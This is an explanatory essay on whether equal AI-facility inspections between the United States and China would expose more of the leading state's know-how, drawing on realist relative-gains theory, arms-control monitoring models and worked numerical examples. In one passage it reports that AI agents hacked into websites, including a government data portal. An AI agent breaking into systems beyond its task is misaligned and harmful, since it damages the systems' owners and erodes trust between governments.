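# The objection that equal AI inspections reveal more about the leading state

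## What AI verification is and where the United States and China stand

AI verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement about artificial intelligence. Such an agreement might limit the size of the AI systems that two states build, or forbid certain uses of them. The evidence might come from inspectors' visits, company records, or instruments on the computers themselves. Governments have inspected one another's missiles and chemical plants for decades but have almost no experience checking one another's AI.

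Realist scholars of international relations hold that a state judges a deal by what it gains compared with its rivals. They object that if two rivals open their AI facilities to each other on equal terms, the one that is ahead may give away more than it learns.

### Models, weights and data centres

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A developer sets the weights by training the model, which involves feeding it huge quantities of text and other data, measuring how far its output is from the right answer, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the model can write software or hold a conversation. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. American companies that build frontier models include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek and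 Alibaba.

Training takes compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. Engineers often measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on two numbers. Running a finished model also takes compute, and the same chips can often do both. An AI data centre is a building that houses these chips, often tens of thousands of them, along with their networking, power and cooling equipment.

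The valuable things in such a place differ greatly in how easily they can be moved. The building is large, hot and hard to hide. The weights are a file, which for a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A rival with a copy could run the model without paying to train it. The know-how that helps build better AI includes training methods, choices of data, system design and practical skill. Some of it is recorded in code and documents, and some is only in the heads of the staff.

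### Who checks whom, and why

Suppose that two states agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and that the first wants to know whether the second is keeping to the limit. The first is then the inspecting state and the second is the host. The specific fact that the inspectors have to establish is the verification target. For this rule, the number of chips at a site and the time they spent on one job would go most of the way. If 50,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they perform 2 × 10^19, and they reach the limit after 5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 58 days. (The inspectors would also need some confidence that the host has no second site that it never declared.)

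Different rules require inspectors to check different things. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governments should start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Counting chips would not show whether anyone was breaking that ban.

A state can gather some of the evidence about a rival without its consent, for example by satellite or espionage. This is called unilateral monitoring. A satellite image can show a new data centre and its power supply, but not whether the chips inside are training one enormous model or answering customers' questions. The reason to negotiate access is to learn what unilateral monitoring misses.

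Equal inspection is verification that gives each party the same rights of access to the other's facilities and records. Both the leader and the follower therefore host inspections and conduct them. The leader is the state whose AI developers are ahead at the frontier, and the follower is the rival trying to close the gap. At present the United States leads and China follows, whatever the exact size of the gap, but the realist argument would apply equally if their positions were reversed. Companies own most of the relevant buildings, so a government that accepts inspection offers access to property and secrets that are not its own.

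The plainest reason to want verification is to catch cheating while there is still time to respond. A state that discovers a forbidden training run a year late discovers a finished model. The risk of exposure also bears on the decision to cheat in the first place. Let G be what a state gains from cheating that nobody notices, L what it loses if the other side finds out, and p the chance of detection. Cheating pays, on this crude account, only while

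(1 − p)G > pL, which is the same as p < G / (G + L).

If the loss from being caught (L) is three times the gain from cheating (G), any chance of detection above 25% removes the incentive to cheat, so verification can deter without being perfect. But if G is nine times L, the chance of detection has to exceed 90%. Anyone who believes that advanced AI will bring a decisive military advantage believes, in effect, that G is very large, and should want either strong verification or no agreement.

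Verification also helps honest states, because a truthful claim does little to calm a rival if the state cannot prove it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* gives an example from the researcher Christopher LaRoche. OpenAI had acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way, LaRoche wrote, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

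### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. In May 2026, during President Donald Trump's visit to China, the two sides agreed to start a new dialogue between governments, as a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which looks ahead to the new talks, counts the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

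In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of the most advanced automated AI development. A day later the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, put the count at 1,224 and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter. The phrase "technical and governance tools" covers more than inspection. Still, a company or country that slows down based only on a rival's promise takes a large risk, and it is hard to see how anyone could pace the whole frontier without some way to check who else is slowing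 down. The letter is fair evidence of demand for verification, though it leaves open what kind its signers would accept.

The talks resumed when Chinese and American trade teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September and held a first session on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng were in charge, China's commerce ministry later said in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Xi's state visit to Washington followed in the same week. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet on the outcome. The fact sheet has two items on AI, or "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name: a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a bilateral channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's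 *Urgent* (2026), has the same two items but uses the term "AI".

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. For verification, the more basic limit is that the sender decides what the channel carries. The September terms give the receiving government no right to inspect the logs, chips or model behind a message.

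In his speech to the Security Council that same week, Amodei proposed starting with small agreements, then building systems that let governments verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Washington and Beijing have instead begun with a two-country version of the last step. That may well be the sensible place for two wary governments to begin, since an alert line doesn't require either to reveal a secret. Trump gave a reason for going no further that the realist would recognise. He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

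Bessent's tone had shifted a little by 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. There, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Back in Washington the next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

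The most specific claim from the Shenzhen talks is about military AI, and it rests on Bessent's word. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he describes the understanding in two ways that do not quite match. He says first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and elsewhere that no "major military operation" should start without a human being. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. VOA reported that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and the Global Times account of the meeting includes only Xi's general phrase about human control, with nothing on military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor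 compliance. Monitoring would be difficult because checking whether an officer really approved a strike, or merely pressed a button after a machine had decided, would require access to the inside of a command system, which is among the things armed forces guard most closely.

At the start of December 2026, the United States and China have an incident channel, a dialogue, a promise of guardrails and an oral report of a military understanding. The terms they have published give neither government a right to inspect anything. The presidents are likely to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, but observers do not expect a treaty soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the news agency AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control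 treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve talks. If Chan is right, being ahead makes it easier for a state to agree to talks, though it could also give that state more to lose from inspections, as the realist fears.

If the two governments ever negotiate inspections, equal access is the likely opening position, since they have already agreed to build their relations on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Each country's inspectors would visit a data centre in the other country for the same number of hours, with the same right to ask for records. How much they learned would depend on what was there to see and how much of it they already knew, so equal access might not reveal the same amount about each side.

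## The objection, premise by premise

A deal can benefit two states and still weaken one relative to the other. The American realist scholar Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that an insecure state facing such a deal asks who will gain more, not just whether both will gain. No higher authority can enforce states' promises or stop them from fighting, so each has to consider what a partner might later do with its gains. Waltz wrote that even large gains for both sides will not bring them to cooperate "so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities".

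Joseph Grieco built on this in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, a 1988 article against the institutionalists, who think that international bodies and rules can help self-interested states to work together. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they care less about getting as much as they can than about stopping others from gaining ground on them. He put the idea into a formula, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, examines in detail. In simpler notation it is

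U = V − k(W − V)

where V is what the state gains from a deal, W is what its rival gains, and U is how much the state values the deal once it has compared the two. The number k is the state's sensitivity to the gap. If k is zero, the state looks only at its own gain. If k is 1, each unit by which the rival gains more cancels one unit of the state's own gain, and if k is 2 it cancels two. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies.

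### The argument applied to AI inspections

Applied to inspections of AI facilities, the argument has five premises:

1. Rivals care about the gap between them.
2. Equal inspection gives both the same access.
3. The leader has more valuable know-how to expose.
4. The follower can turn what it sees into capability.
5. What the leader learns about the follower does not make up for this.

The leader should therefore refuse equal inspection, or demand unequal terms.

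Negotiators could measure "the same access" in different ways, such as by the number of sites visited or the share of sites visited. If each side visited five sites a year, and one country had ten sites and the other fifty, inspectors would see half of the sites in the first country and a tenth in the second. The argument works under any such measure, as long as the follower's inspectors get inside the places where the leader's engineers do their most advanced work.

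What the inspectors might see there depends on the rule. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes an international team visiting an AI developer to check that it runs only authorised code, properly tests its models and applies safeguards, and has a sound safety culture. To check the code, somebody has to examine it or at least compare it with an approved copy. A leading company's code may contain a training method that nobody in the rival country has worked out. The same paper lists concealing code and intellectual property among the ways a developer could frustrate inspectors. A company that conceals part of its code may therefore be protecting a legitimate secret or hiding a violation, and an inspector who cannot see the code will struggle to tell which.

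A secret seen during an inspection helps the follower only if its inspectors understand it, remember or record it, and get it to engineers with enough chips and skill to use it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an AI pause between a leader and a follower, in which 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. But that figure follows from the assumptions of an illustrative scenario, not from measurement, and it covers the spread of ideas in general.

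The leader's inspectors would learn something too. The fifth premise is about what they learn beyond whether the follower is keeping the rule, such as how far behind the follower really is, or a cheap training technique that the leader's own engineers had missed. Assurance that the follower is keeping the rule should not count here, because it is already part of the agreement's value to the leader.

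Under unequal terms, the leader might admit fewer inspectors than it sends, accept only inspectors from neutral countries, or insist on receiving more of the results. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes a clause under which the treaty's technical body passes all the information it receives or generates to the United States, unfiltered. Unless China had a matching right, such a clause would put the United States in a much better position than an equal inspection would. It is also hard to imagine China signing it.

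Even if all five premises are true, they show only that inspections would shift the balance towards the follower. The conclusion that the leader should refuse holds only if this shift would outweigh what the leader gains from the agreement, which the premises don't establish.

### Who makes the argument

It is hard to find anyone who has made the whole argument about AI. The closest statement comes from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), a paper on research that rival states might do together to make AI safer. A state that leads in AI, or is thought to lead, may be unwilling to take part if the work would let its rival gain on it. The rival could benefit from the results, or from the knowledge and resources it gets access to along the way. This is Waltz's worry applied to joint research, and it does not concern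 whether the terms are equal. Bucknall and colleagues draw on game theory and present the worry as something that rivals "might articulate", without attributing it to any government. Their conclusion is fairly encouraging for inspections, since they identify verification research as one of the areas best suited to cooperation.

Other writers warn that inspections reveal too much without saying that the leader suffers more. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports a common criticism of arms control, that a state which opens itself up may reveal military weaknesses for an adversary to exploit. This could happen to a follower as easily as to a leader. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons because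 they feared for their trade secrets. Losing those secrets would have been an absolute loss, no matter who obtained them.

Among officials, Trump comes nearest with his reluctance to add guardrails, but he was talking about limits on AI and not about inspectors.

The five-premise argument is a reconstruction from two sources. The concern with the gap comes from Grieco. The idea that monitoring is dangerous comes from Coe and Vaynman (2020). Their paper, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argues that the main obstacle to arms control is the need for monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance but not so much that it threatens the host's security, which they call the transparency–security trade-off. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their theory to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, though an agreement limited to superintelligence, meaning AI far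 more capable than people, might survive an imperfect trade-off. The reconstruction adds the claim that the same monitoring threatens the leader more than the follower.

### Cheating, cost and double standards

People often raise three other objections to AI inspections that are easy to confuse with this one. The most familiar is that the other side will cheat and the inspectors will miss it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes this as its main problem, and assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. But even if inspections were perfect and nobody cheated, the leader's know-how would still leak. Giving inspectors more access, the usual answer to cheating, would make the leakage worse.

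James Fearon argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states first have to bargain over which of many possible agreements to adopt, and then have to enforce the one they chose. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, likewise separate the worry that a partner will cheat from disagreement over which version of a deal to accept when different versions favour different states. Inspections are for enforcement, but the leader's objection arises earlier, in the bargaining, because the terms of inspection can favour one side.

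Another complaint is that verification costs too much. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, thought that states would probably be less willing to accept costly checks for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was then a fairly low priority. Cost can prevent an agreement or shorten it. In the main example of Gan's model, a pause is worth keeping for both sides until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. However, Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up and leaves out the loss of security from being watched, which is the realist's entire concern. The leader would lose just as much security if a third country paid for all the monitoring.

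States that complain about double standards object to unequal treatment, whereas the leader in the realist argument objects to equal treatment. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, five states may keep nuclear weapons while the rest promise not to acquire them and accept inspections to prove it, and many of the rest resent this. If the leader wins special terms to protect its know-how, the follower can fairly complain of a double standard, but if the follower insists on strict equality, the leader has its reason to walk away.

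### A worked example

Invented numbers make the argument easier to test. Suppose an agreement to limit dangerous AI development is worth 10 to each side, compared with having no agreement. Inspections leak some of the leader's know-how. The leader loses 1, perhaps because its companies lose some business, and the follower gains 4 in new capability. Suppose also that the follower's secrets are worth nothing to the leader, which accepts the realist's fifth premise in full.

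The leader then gains V = 10 − 1 = 9, and the follower gains W = 10 + 4 = 14. The gap is 5, so

U = 9 − 5k.

The leader gets zero without an agreement, so it refuses the deal if U is below zero, which happens when k exceeds 1.8. To refuse, the leader has to mind each unit of the follower's advantage almost twice as much as it values a unit of its own gain. If k is 1, it values the deal at 4 and signs, even though it knows the follower gets more.

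The same calculation works for any numbers. Let B be the benefit that each side gets from the agreement, c what leakage costs the leader, and f what it gives the follower. Then V is B − c, W is B + f, and the gap between them is c + f. The leader refuses when

k > (B − c) / (c + f).

The table shows how the answer moves when one number changes. All the values are illustrative.

| Case | Leader's gain (V) | Follower's gain (W) | Gap | Leader refuses when k exceeds |
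|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 10 | 10 | 0 | no value of k |
| Main example | 9 | 14 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Follower can use only a quarter of what it sees | 9 | 11 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Agreement is worth 30 to each side | 29 | 34 | 5 | 5.8 |

The result depends mainly on how much of what inspections reveal the follower can use and how much both sides would lose without an agreement, and hardly at all on the leader's direct loss.

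Grieco also stated his view as a flat rule that a state will turn down or leave an arrangement if it believes its partners are gaining more. Lieshout points out that the rule and the formula can conflict. If a state expects 25 from a deal and its rival expects 60, the state refuses under the rule. With k at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts. Lieshout counts this as a fault in the formula, because Grieco meant k to make cooperation harder. The formula is more useful for inspections, because every inspection leaks something, and under the flat rule even a trivial leak would be enough for a state to reject or leave an agreement.

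Lieshout's other criticism is that Grieco ignores what happens if the states do not cooperate. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an ally that stands to gain far more from the alliance. In the example, the 10 already takes into account what happens without cooperation, and a government that feared an uncontrolled race would choose a much higher figure. Gan borrows a scenario in which unrestrained development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and treats this as the upper end of a range. Someone who believed even his lower figure of 25% would consider a leak of training methods a minor loss by comparison.

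Governments may not see it that way. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the great powers have shown little interest in nuclear arms control partly because their leaders do not think failing to agree will harm them much. During the Cold War, that changed only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. If leaders think about AI in the same way, B is small, and even moderate concern for the gap could stop them from agreeing.

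### How much do rivals care about the gap?

The objection now depends on k, which scholars disagreed about for years after Grieco's article. Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that concern for relative gains is strongest between two states and weakens quickly as the number of important states grows. Two countries that cooperate both gain relative to those that stay outside, so a state that worries about several rivals has a reason to join even an unequal deal. As Keohane and Martin summarise his result, relative gains are unlikely to have much effect if the shared benefits are substantial or if more than two states are involved.

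The worked example can show why the number of rivals matters, though the calculations here are not Snidal's. Suppose the leader compares itself with a weighted average of all its rivals, and rivals other than the follower gain nothing from the agreement. If the follower has nine tenths of the weight, the average rival gains 12.6, the gap shrinks from 5 to 3.6, and the leader refuses only when k exceeds 2.5. If the follower has half of the weight, the average rival gains 7, which is less than the leader's 9, so caring about relative gains gives the leader a reason to sign.

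Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, asked why a state should care about the gap. In his model, states want only absolute gains. They first decide whether to cooperate and then whether to fight, and a state that gained more in the first stage is stronger in the second. If war would do little enough damage to be a real option, a partner's larger gain threatens everything a state hopes to keep, and cooperation breaks down. If war is too destructive for anybody to start, the gap is harmless and the states can cooperate. In Powell's account, k depends on what a rival could do with its gain and is not a fixed trait of states. According to an essay at E-International Relations, Powell also objected that repeated dealings, the standard remedy for cheating, do not remove the threat of war.

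Grieco accepted only part of this. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, he objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other important reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains.

Robert Keohane, the best-known institutionalist, made a broader reply with Lisa Martin. They agree that relative gains can matter, but object that realists state this as a general law when it holds only under certain conditions, such as when there are few major powers or when weapons favour the attacker. They point out that John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, wrote that states must be motivated primarily by relative gains, but conceded later in the same article that this may not hold when the threat of aggressive war is low, as when both sides have nuclear forces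 that could survive a first strike.

Keohane and Martin also think that institutions can ease the fear of unequal gains by showing states who is gaining what and helping to even out the gains over time. In the example, if the follower gave the leader something worth 2.5, each would end up with 11.5, and the leader would have no reason to refuse, whatever its k. But the transfer would have to count in the same terms as the leak, and a trade concession may be poor compensation for a military advantage.

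An institution can reassure allies by publishing their military spending only if that information is harmless to share. This approach is harder to apply to AI inspections, because the shared information may itself create the inequality. To show the leader that the follower had learned little, someone would have to know both what the follower's inspectors saw and what its engineers could do with it. The follower would be unlikely to want to reveal what its engineers could do.

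Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, thinks the debate over absolute and relative gains obscures more than it reveals, because any division of a good is relative. If two countries dispute a piece of land, whatever one keeps, the other goes without. Know-how is a little different, since the leader still has its training method after the follower has copied it, so in the example the leader can lose 1 from the leak while the follower gains 4. Still, Miller's point implies that a government doesn't have to believe in realism to bargain hard over inspections.

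The United States and China meet Snidal's condition better than most pairs of states, since their companies lead the field and each government treats the other as its main competitor in AI. Other countries matter as buyers, suppliers and allies, but Washington would probably give them less than half the weight when judging who was catching up with the United States.

Powell's condition is harder to judge. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and a war between them would be enormously destructive, which ought to make each less afraid of the other's gains. But AI might weaken that protection, for example by helping one side find the other's missile submarines or break into its command networks. How much each government fears the other's gains also depends on what leaks. A better way to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice has little use in war, while a more efficient way to train models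 could improve almost anything a military does with AI. The same government might therefore reasonably have a low k for one inspection and a high k for another.

American behaviour gives some evidence that k is above zero. Bucknall and colleagues describe US controls on chip sales to China as explicitly designed to protect an American advantage in AI. Suppose that under the controls the United States loses 1 unit of value in sales and China loses 3 in computing power. By Grieco's formula, the United States values the policy at −1 + 2k, which is positive only if k is above 0.5. If China lost only 1.5, k would have to be above 2. The real losses are uncertain and the controls may have other purposes, so they show that Washington will accept some loss to keep its lead, but not that it would turn down a valuable agreement to do so.

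There is also evidence on the other side. In the early 1960s the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union and the stakes were very high, yet it gave its rival, for nothing, the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both sides saw a clear benefit in preventing accidents (a large B in the example) and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive weapons information (a small leak).

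Grieco's flat rule is too strong even for bitter rivals, but institutionalists are too optimistic in hoping that shared benefits will usually outweigh worries about who gains more when two states each see the other as the main threat. The first premise holds for the United States and China in a moderate form. Each will accept a deal that helps the other somewhat more if the deal is valuable and the difference has little military use. Whether the leading state should refuse equal inspections then depends mostly on how much more it would reveal than its rival, and how much of that the rival could use.

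## Whether the leader has more to expose

The realist's third premise is that the leader has more valuable know-how to expose than the follower. This seems almost true by definition, since being ahead in AI is largely a matter of knowing things that rivals don't. But inspectors would see more than know-how, and a state with many secrets may still be able to tolerate an inspection. Coe and Vaynman's model of the transparency–security trade-off helps to separate these issues.

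### How much monitoring a deal needs

In the model, two states bargain repeatedly over how to divide something of value, such as territory. One, the arming state, can invest in a new weapon. The other, the monitoring state, can either offer a division or take a step such as going to war, imposing sanctions, backing a coup or building up its own arms. Coe and Vaynman treat these steps alike because each involves some loss for the monitoring state but protects its relative power.

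In every period the arming state also chooses whether to be open or closed to monitoring. The monitoring state always has its own spies and satellites, and openness adds inspectors or official reports, which raise the chance of detecting an investment. The monitoring state may miss an investment but never detects one that didn't happen. Investments can also fail, and then the arming state has to invest again.

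Without a deal, the arming state invests and stays closed. Coe and Vaynman explain in their appendix that it does so because openness would leave it weaker in a conflict, not to hide its plans, since both sides already expect it to arm. A state that turns inspectors away may therefore have no violation to hide.

Under a deal, the arming state promises not to invest and receives a better division in return. It will keep the promise if cheating would lose it at least as much as it could expect to gain. In simpler notation than the original, the condition is

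δ[q + d(1 − q)]R ≥ δqT − e

Here q is the chance that one period's investment succeeds, and d is the chance that the monitoring state detects an investment that fails. R is what the deal saves the two states by avoiding arming or conflict, which is also the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward. A cheat loses the reward if its investment succeeds, because both sides then know about the weapon, or if the investment fails and the monitoring state detects it. T is what the weapon is worth to the arming state, compared with being caught and punished, and e is the cost of the investment. The factor δ, slightly below 1, reduces the value of anything that comes a period later. Solving for d gives

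d ≥ [(δqT − e) / (δR) − q] / (1 − q)

The right-hand side is the floor, the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating.

Some invented numbers show how the floor behaves. Let δ be 0.9, T be 3, e be 0.085 and q be 0.10, and suppose that without a deal the monitoring state would tolerate the arming rather than fight. The arming state would then spend 0.085 each period until it succeeded, for an average total of 0.447 after discounting. A deal would save that amount (R), and the floor is 0.40. If the arming state is slightly more skilled, so that q is 0.12, its expected gain from cheating rises from 0.185 to 0.239. R falls to 0.409, because the state would succeed sooner and so spend less, and the floor rises to 0.60.

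Coe and Vaynman make the same point about nuclear weapons. The more proficient a state is in nuclear technology, the more closely others have to monitor its promise not to build a bomb, because a secret effort is more likely to succeed quickly. The minimum monitoring needed also depends on how much difference a violation would make. Limiting a proficient state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, since the hundred-and-first weapon matters far less than the first. By the same reasoning, a complete halt to frontier training would need closer monitoring than a generous cap.

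The assumption that successful cheating becomes known fits AI less well than bombs. Coe and Vaynman justify it on the grounds that a newly armed state wants its rival to know about its weapons, so that it can demand a better division. A government that had secretly trained a powerful model might gain more by using it quietly, for instance to break into foreign networks. Cheating would then be safer than the formula implies, and the floor would be higher.

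### How much exposure the host can bear

Openness also helps the monitoring state in any later conflict. Its inspectors may include spies who recruit sources or choose targets for an air strike, and its analysts may infer more from an official report than the host meant to disclose. Let X(d) be what the monitoring state expects to get from a conflict when the host is open enough that the chance of detection is d. X increases with d.

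A deal has to give the monitoring state at least X(d), or it will do better by breaking the deal and exploiting what it has learned. It also has to give the arming state at least Y, which is what that state could get by shutting the inspectors out and then investing. If N is the total value of what they are dividing, both can be satisfied only while

X(d) + Y ≤ N

The ceiling is the highest d for which this holds.

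To continue the example, a prize worth 1 in every period is worth 10 in total when δ is 0.9, so N is 10. Suppose the arming state expects 3 from a conflict without the new weapon and 6 with it. With q back at 0.10, Y is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 3 − 0.085/0.9, or about 3.2, so X can be at most 6.8. If the monitoring state expects 5 with only its own spies and satellites, which give it a detection chance of 0.1, its prospects can improve by 1.8. The ceiling on its detection chance is then 0.5 if each further 0.1 of detection improves its prospects by 0.45, and about 0.8 if each 0.1 improves them by only 0.26.

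A deal that relies on inspections requires the floor to be no higher than the ceiling. If inspections leaked nothing useful, there would be no ceiling. Coe and Vaynman prove that some deal would then always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, even with imperfect monitoring.

AI know-how fits into this model because X covers arms races as well as wars. A training method that the follower learned during inspections would help it in a race if the agreement broke down. In this model, the third premise is that X rises faster when the leader hosts the inspections.

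The states in Coe and Vaynman's model care only about their own results, and a leak is dangerous because it may tempt the other side to break the deal. In Grieco's formula, by contrast, the leader minds the follower's gain even if the deal lasts forever. A leader with both worries would tolerate less exposure than the ceiling allows.

### Equal terms for two unequal states

In the main version of the model, only one state arms and only one monitors. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and monitor, each with its own level of openness. They find that a deal with mutual inspections is possible if the trade-off between transparency and security is mild enough for both states, and that no deal is possible if it is too severe for either. They do not consider what happens if the two levels of openness have to be the same, so the extension to equal inspection that follows is not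 theirs.

Each state now has its own floor and ceiling as a host. A common level of inspection has to be at least the higher floor and at most the lower ceiling. Unequal inspection is easier to arrange, because each state's level only has to lie between its own floor and ceiling. All the values in the table are illustrative.

| Case | Leader's floor and ceiling | Follower's floor and ceiling | Equal inspection | Unequal inspection |
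|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower needs closer monitoring | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.8 | Fails | Works |
| Leader needs closer monitoring | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.8 | Fails | Fails |
| Leader needs closer monitoring but leaks less | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.4 and 0.8 | Works | Works |

The top row shows the realist's case. The follower needs monitoring of at least 0.6, and the leader can accept no more than 0.5, so no single level works for both. If the leader accepts 0.45 and the follower 0.7, both are deterred from cheating and neither is dangerously exposed.

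The middle row swaps the two floors, and the leader's position becomes worse than the realist claims. The follower now needs to monitor the leader at 0.6, but the leader can bear only 0.5. Special terms for the leader no longer help, because any it could safely accept would not reassure the follower. This case matters because a state that is ahead in AI is presumably also more proficient, and on Coe and Vaynman's argument proficient states need closer monitoring. A leader that demands lighter inspection for itself may therefore be asking for terms the follower cannot grant.

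In the bottom row, the leader still has the lower ceiling, so it is still more exposed. But equal inspection works at any level from 0.6 to 0.7, so the third premise can be true without giving the leader a reason to refuse.

The table makes two simplifications. First, it treats the four numbers as fixed. In the two-sided version of the model, a state that learns more about its rival can also demand more for staying in the deal, and both states' demands come out of the same total. Second, it assumes that equal access produces equal detection. Suppose unilateral monitoring gives a detection chance of 0.3 in a fairly open leading state and 0.1 in a closed follower, and the same programme of visits adds 0.3 in each. Detection then reaches 0.6 in the leading state and 0.4 in the follower, matching the floors in the lower two rows. An open leader may therefore need closer monitoring overall without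 needing more inspectors.

### What inspectors could learn at a data centre

How quickly a state's risk rises with inspection depends on what there is to see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes several checks governments might use. Inspectors could compare a building with its declared design, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites, to check for hidden rooms full of chips. Cameras could show whether anyone had moved or tampered with the chips, and suppliers' records could point to undeclared data centres. Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors in a data centre could gather detailed information about the installed hardware and its vulnerabilities. Even a visit to confirm the amount of compute could reveal what kind of security systems the site uses.

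Inspectors might learn know-how, and they might also learn targeting information, which helps a rival attack, sabotage or infiltrate the host. The table roughly sorts the main items into these two categories, though several belong partly to both.

| Item | Value as know-how | Value as targeting information |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Low | Shows how much the site matters and how much compute the host has |
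| Network layout | Shows how to make thousands of chips work on one job | Shows which connections to cut |
| Cooling and power | Some useful engineering | Shows where sabotage would stop the site |
| Operating software | Shows how to keep a long training run going when chips fail | May contain flaws that hackers can use |
| Training code | High, since it contains the training methods | Low |
| Training data | High, since it shows what the host selected and what it left out | Low, unless the data are themselves secret |
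| Weights | A copy provides the capability without the know-how | Allows a search for ways to fool the host's systems |
| Staff | High, if they talk freely about their work | Shows whom to recruit, hire away or threaten |
| Security weaknesses | None directly | Very high |
| How far ahead the host is | Shows which approaches are worth trying | Shows when pressure or attack might succeed |

If an inspector learns how a site's doors, networks and guards work, a rival's hackers might later use that knowledge to steal the weights and training code, even though the inspector learned nothing about AI. Targeting information can give a rival know-how, so an agreement that kept inspectors away from all code would not necessarily keep the code secret.

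The location of chips is also sensitive. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that inspectors would find it very useful to check that every chip is where its owner declared it to be. But an army that depends on AI would not want a rival to know where all its chips are, and someone planning a cyberattack could use the same information even in peacetime. Harack and colleagues think that businesses would usually care much less about this than armed forces, so the danger of revealing chip locations could depend on who uses the chips.

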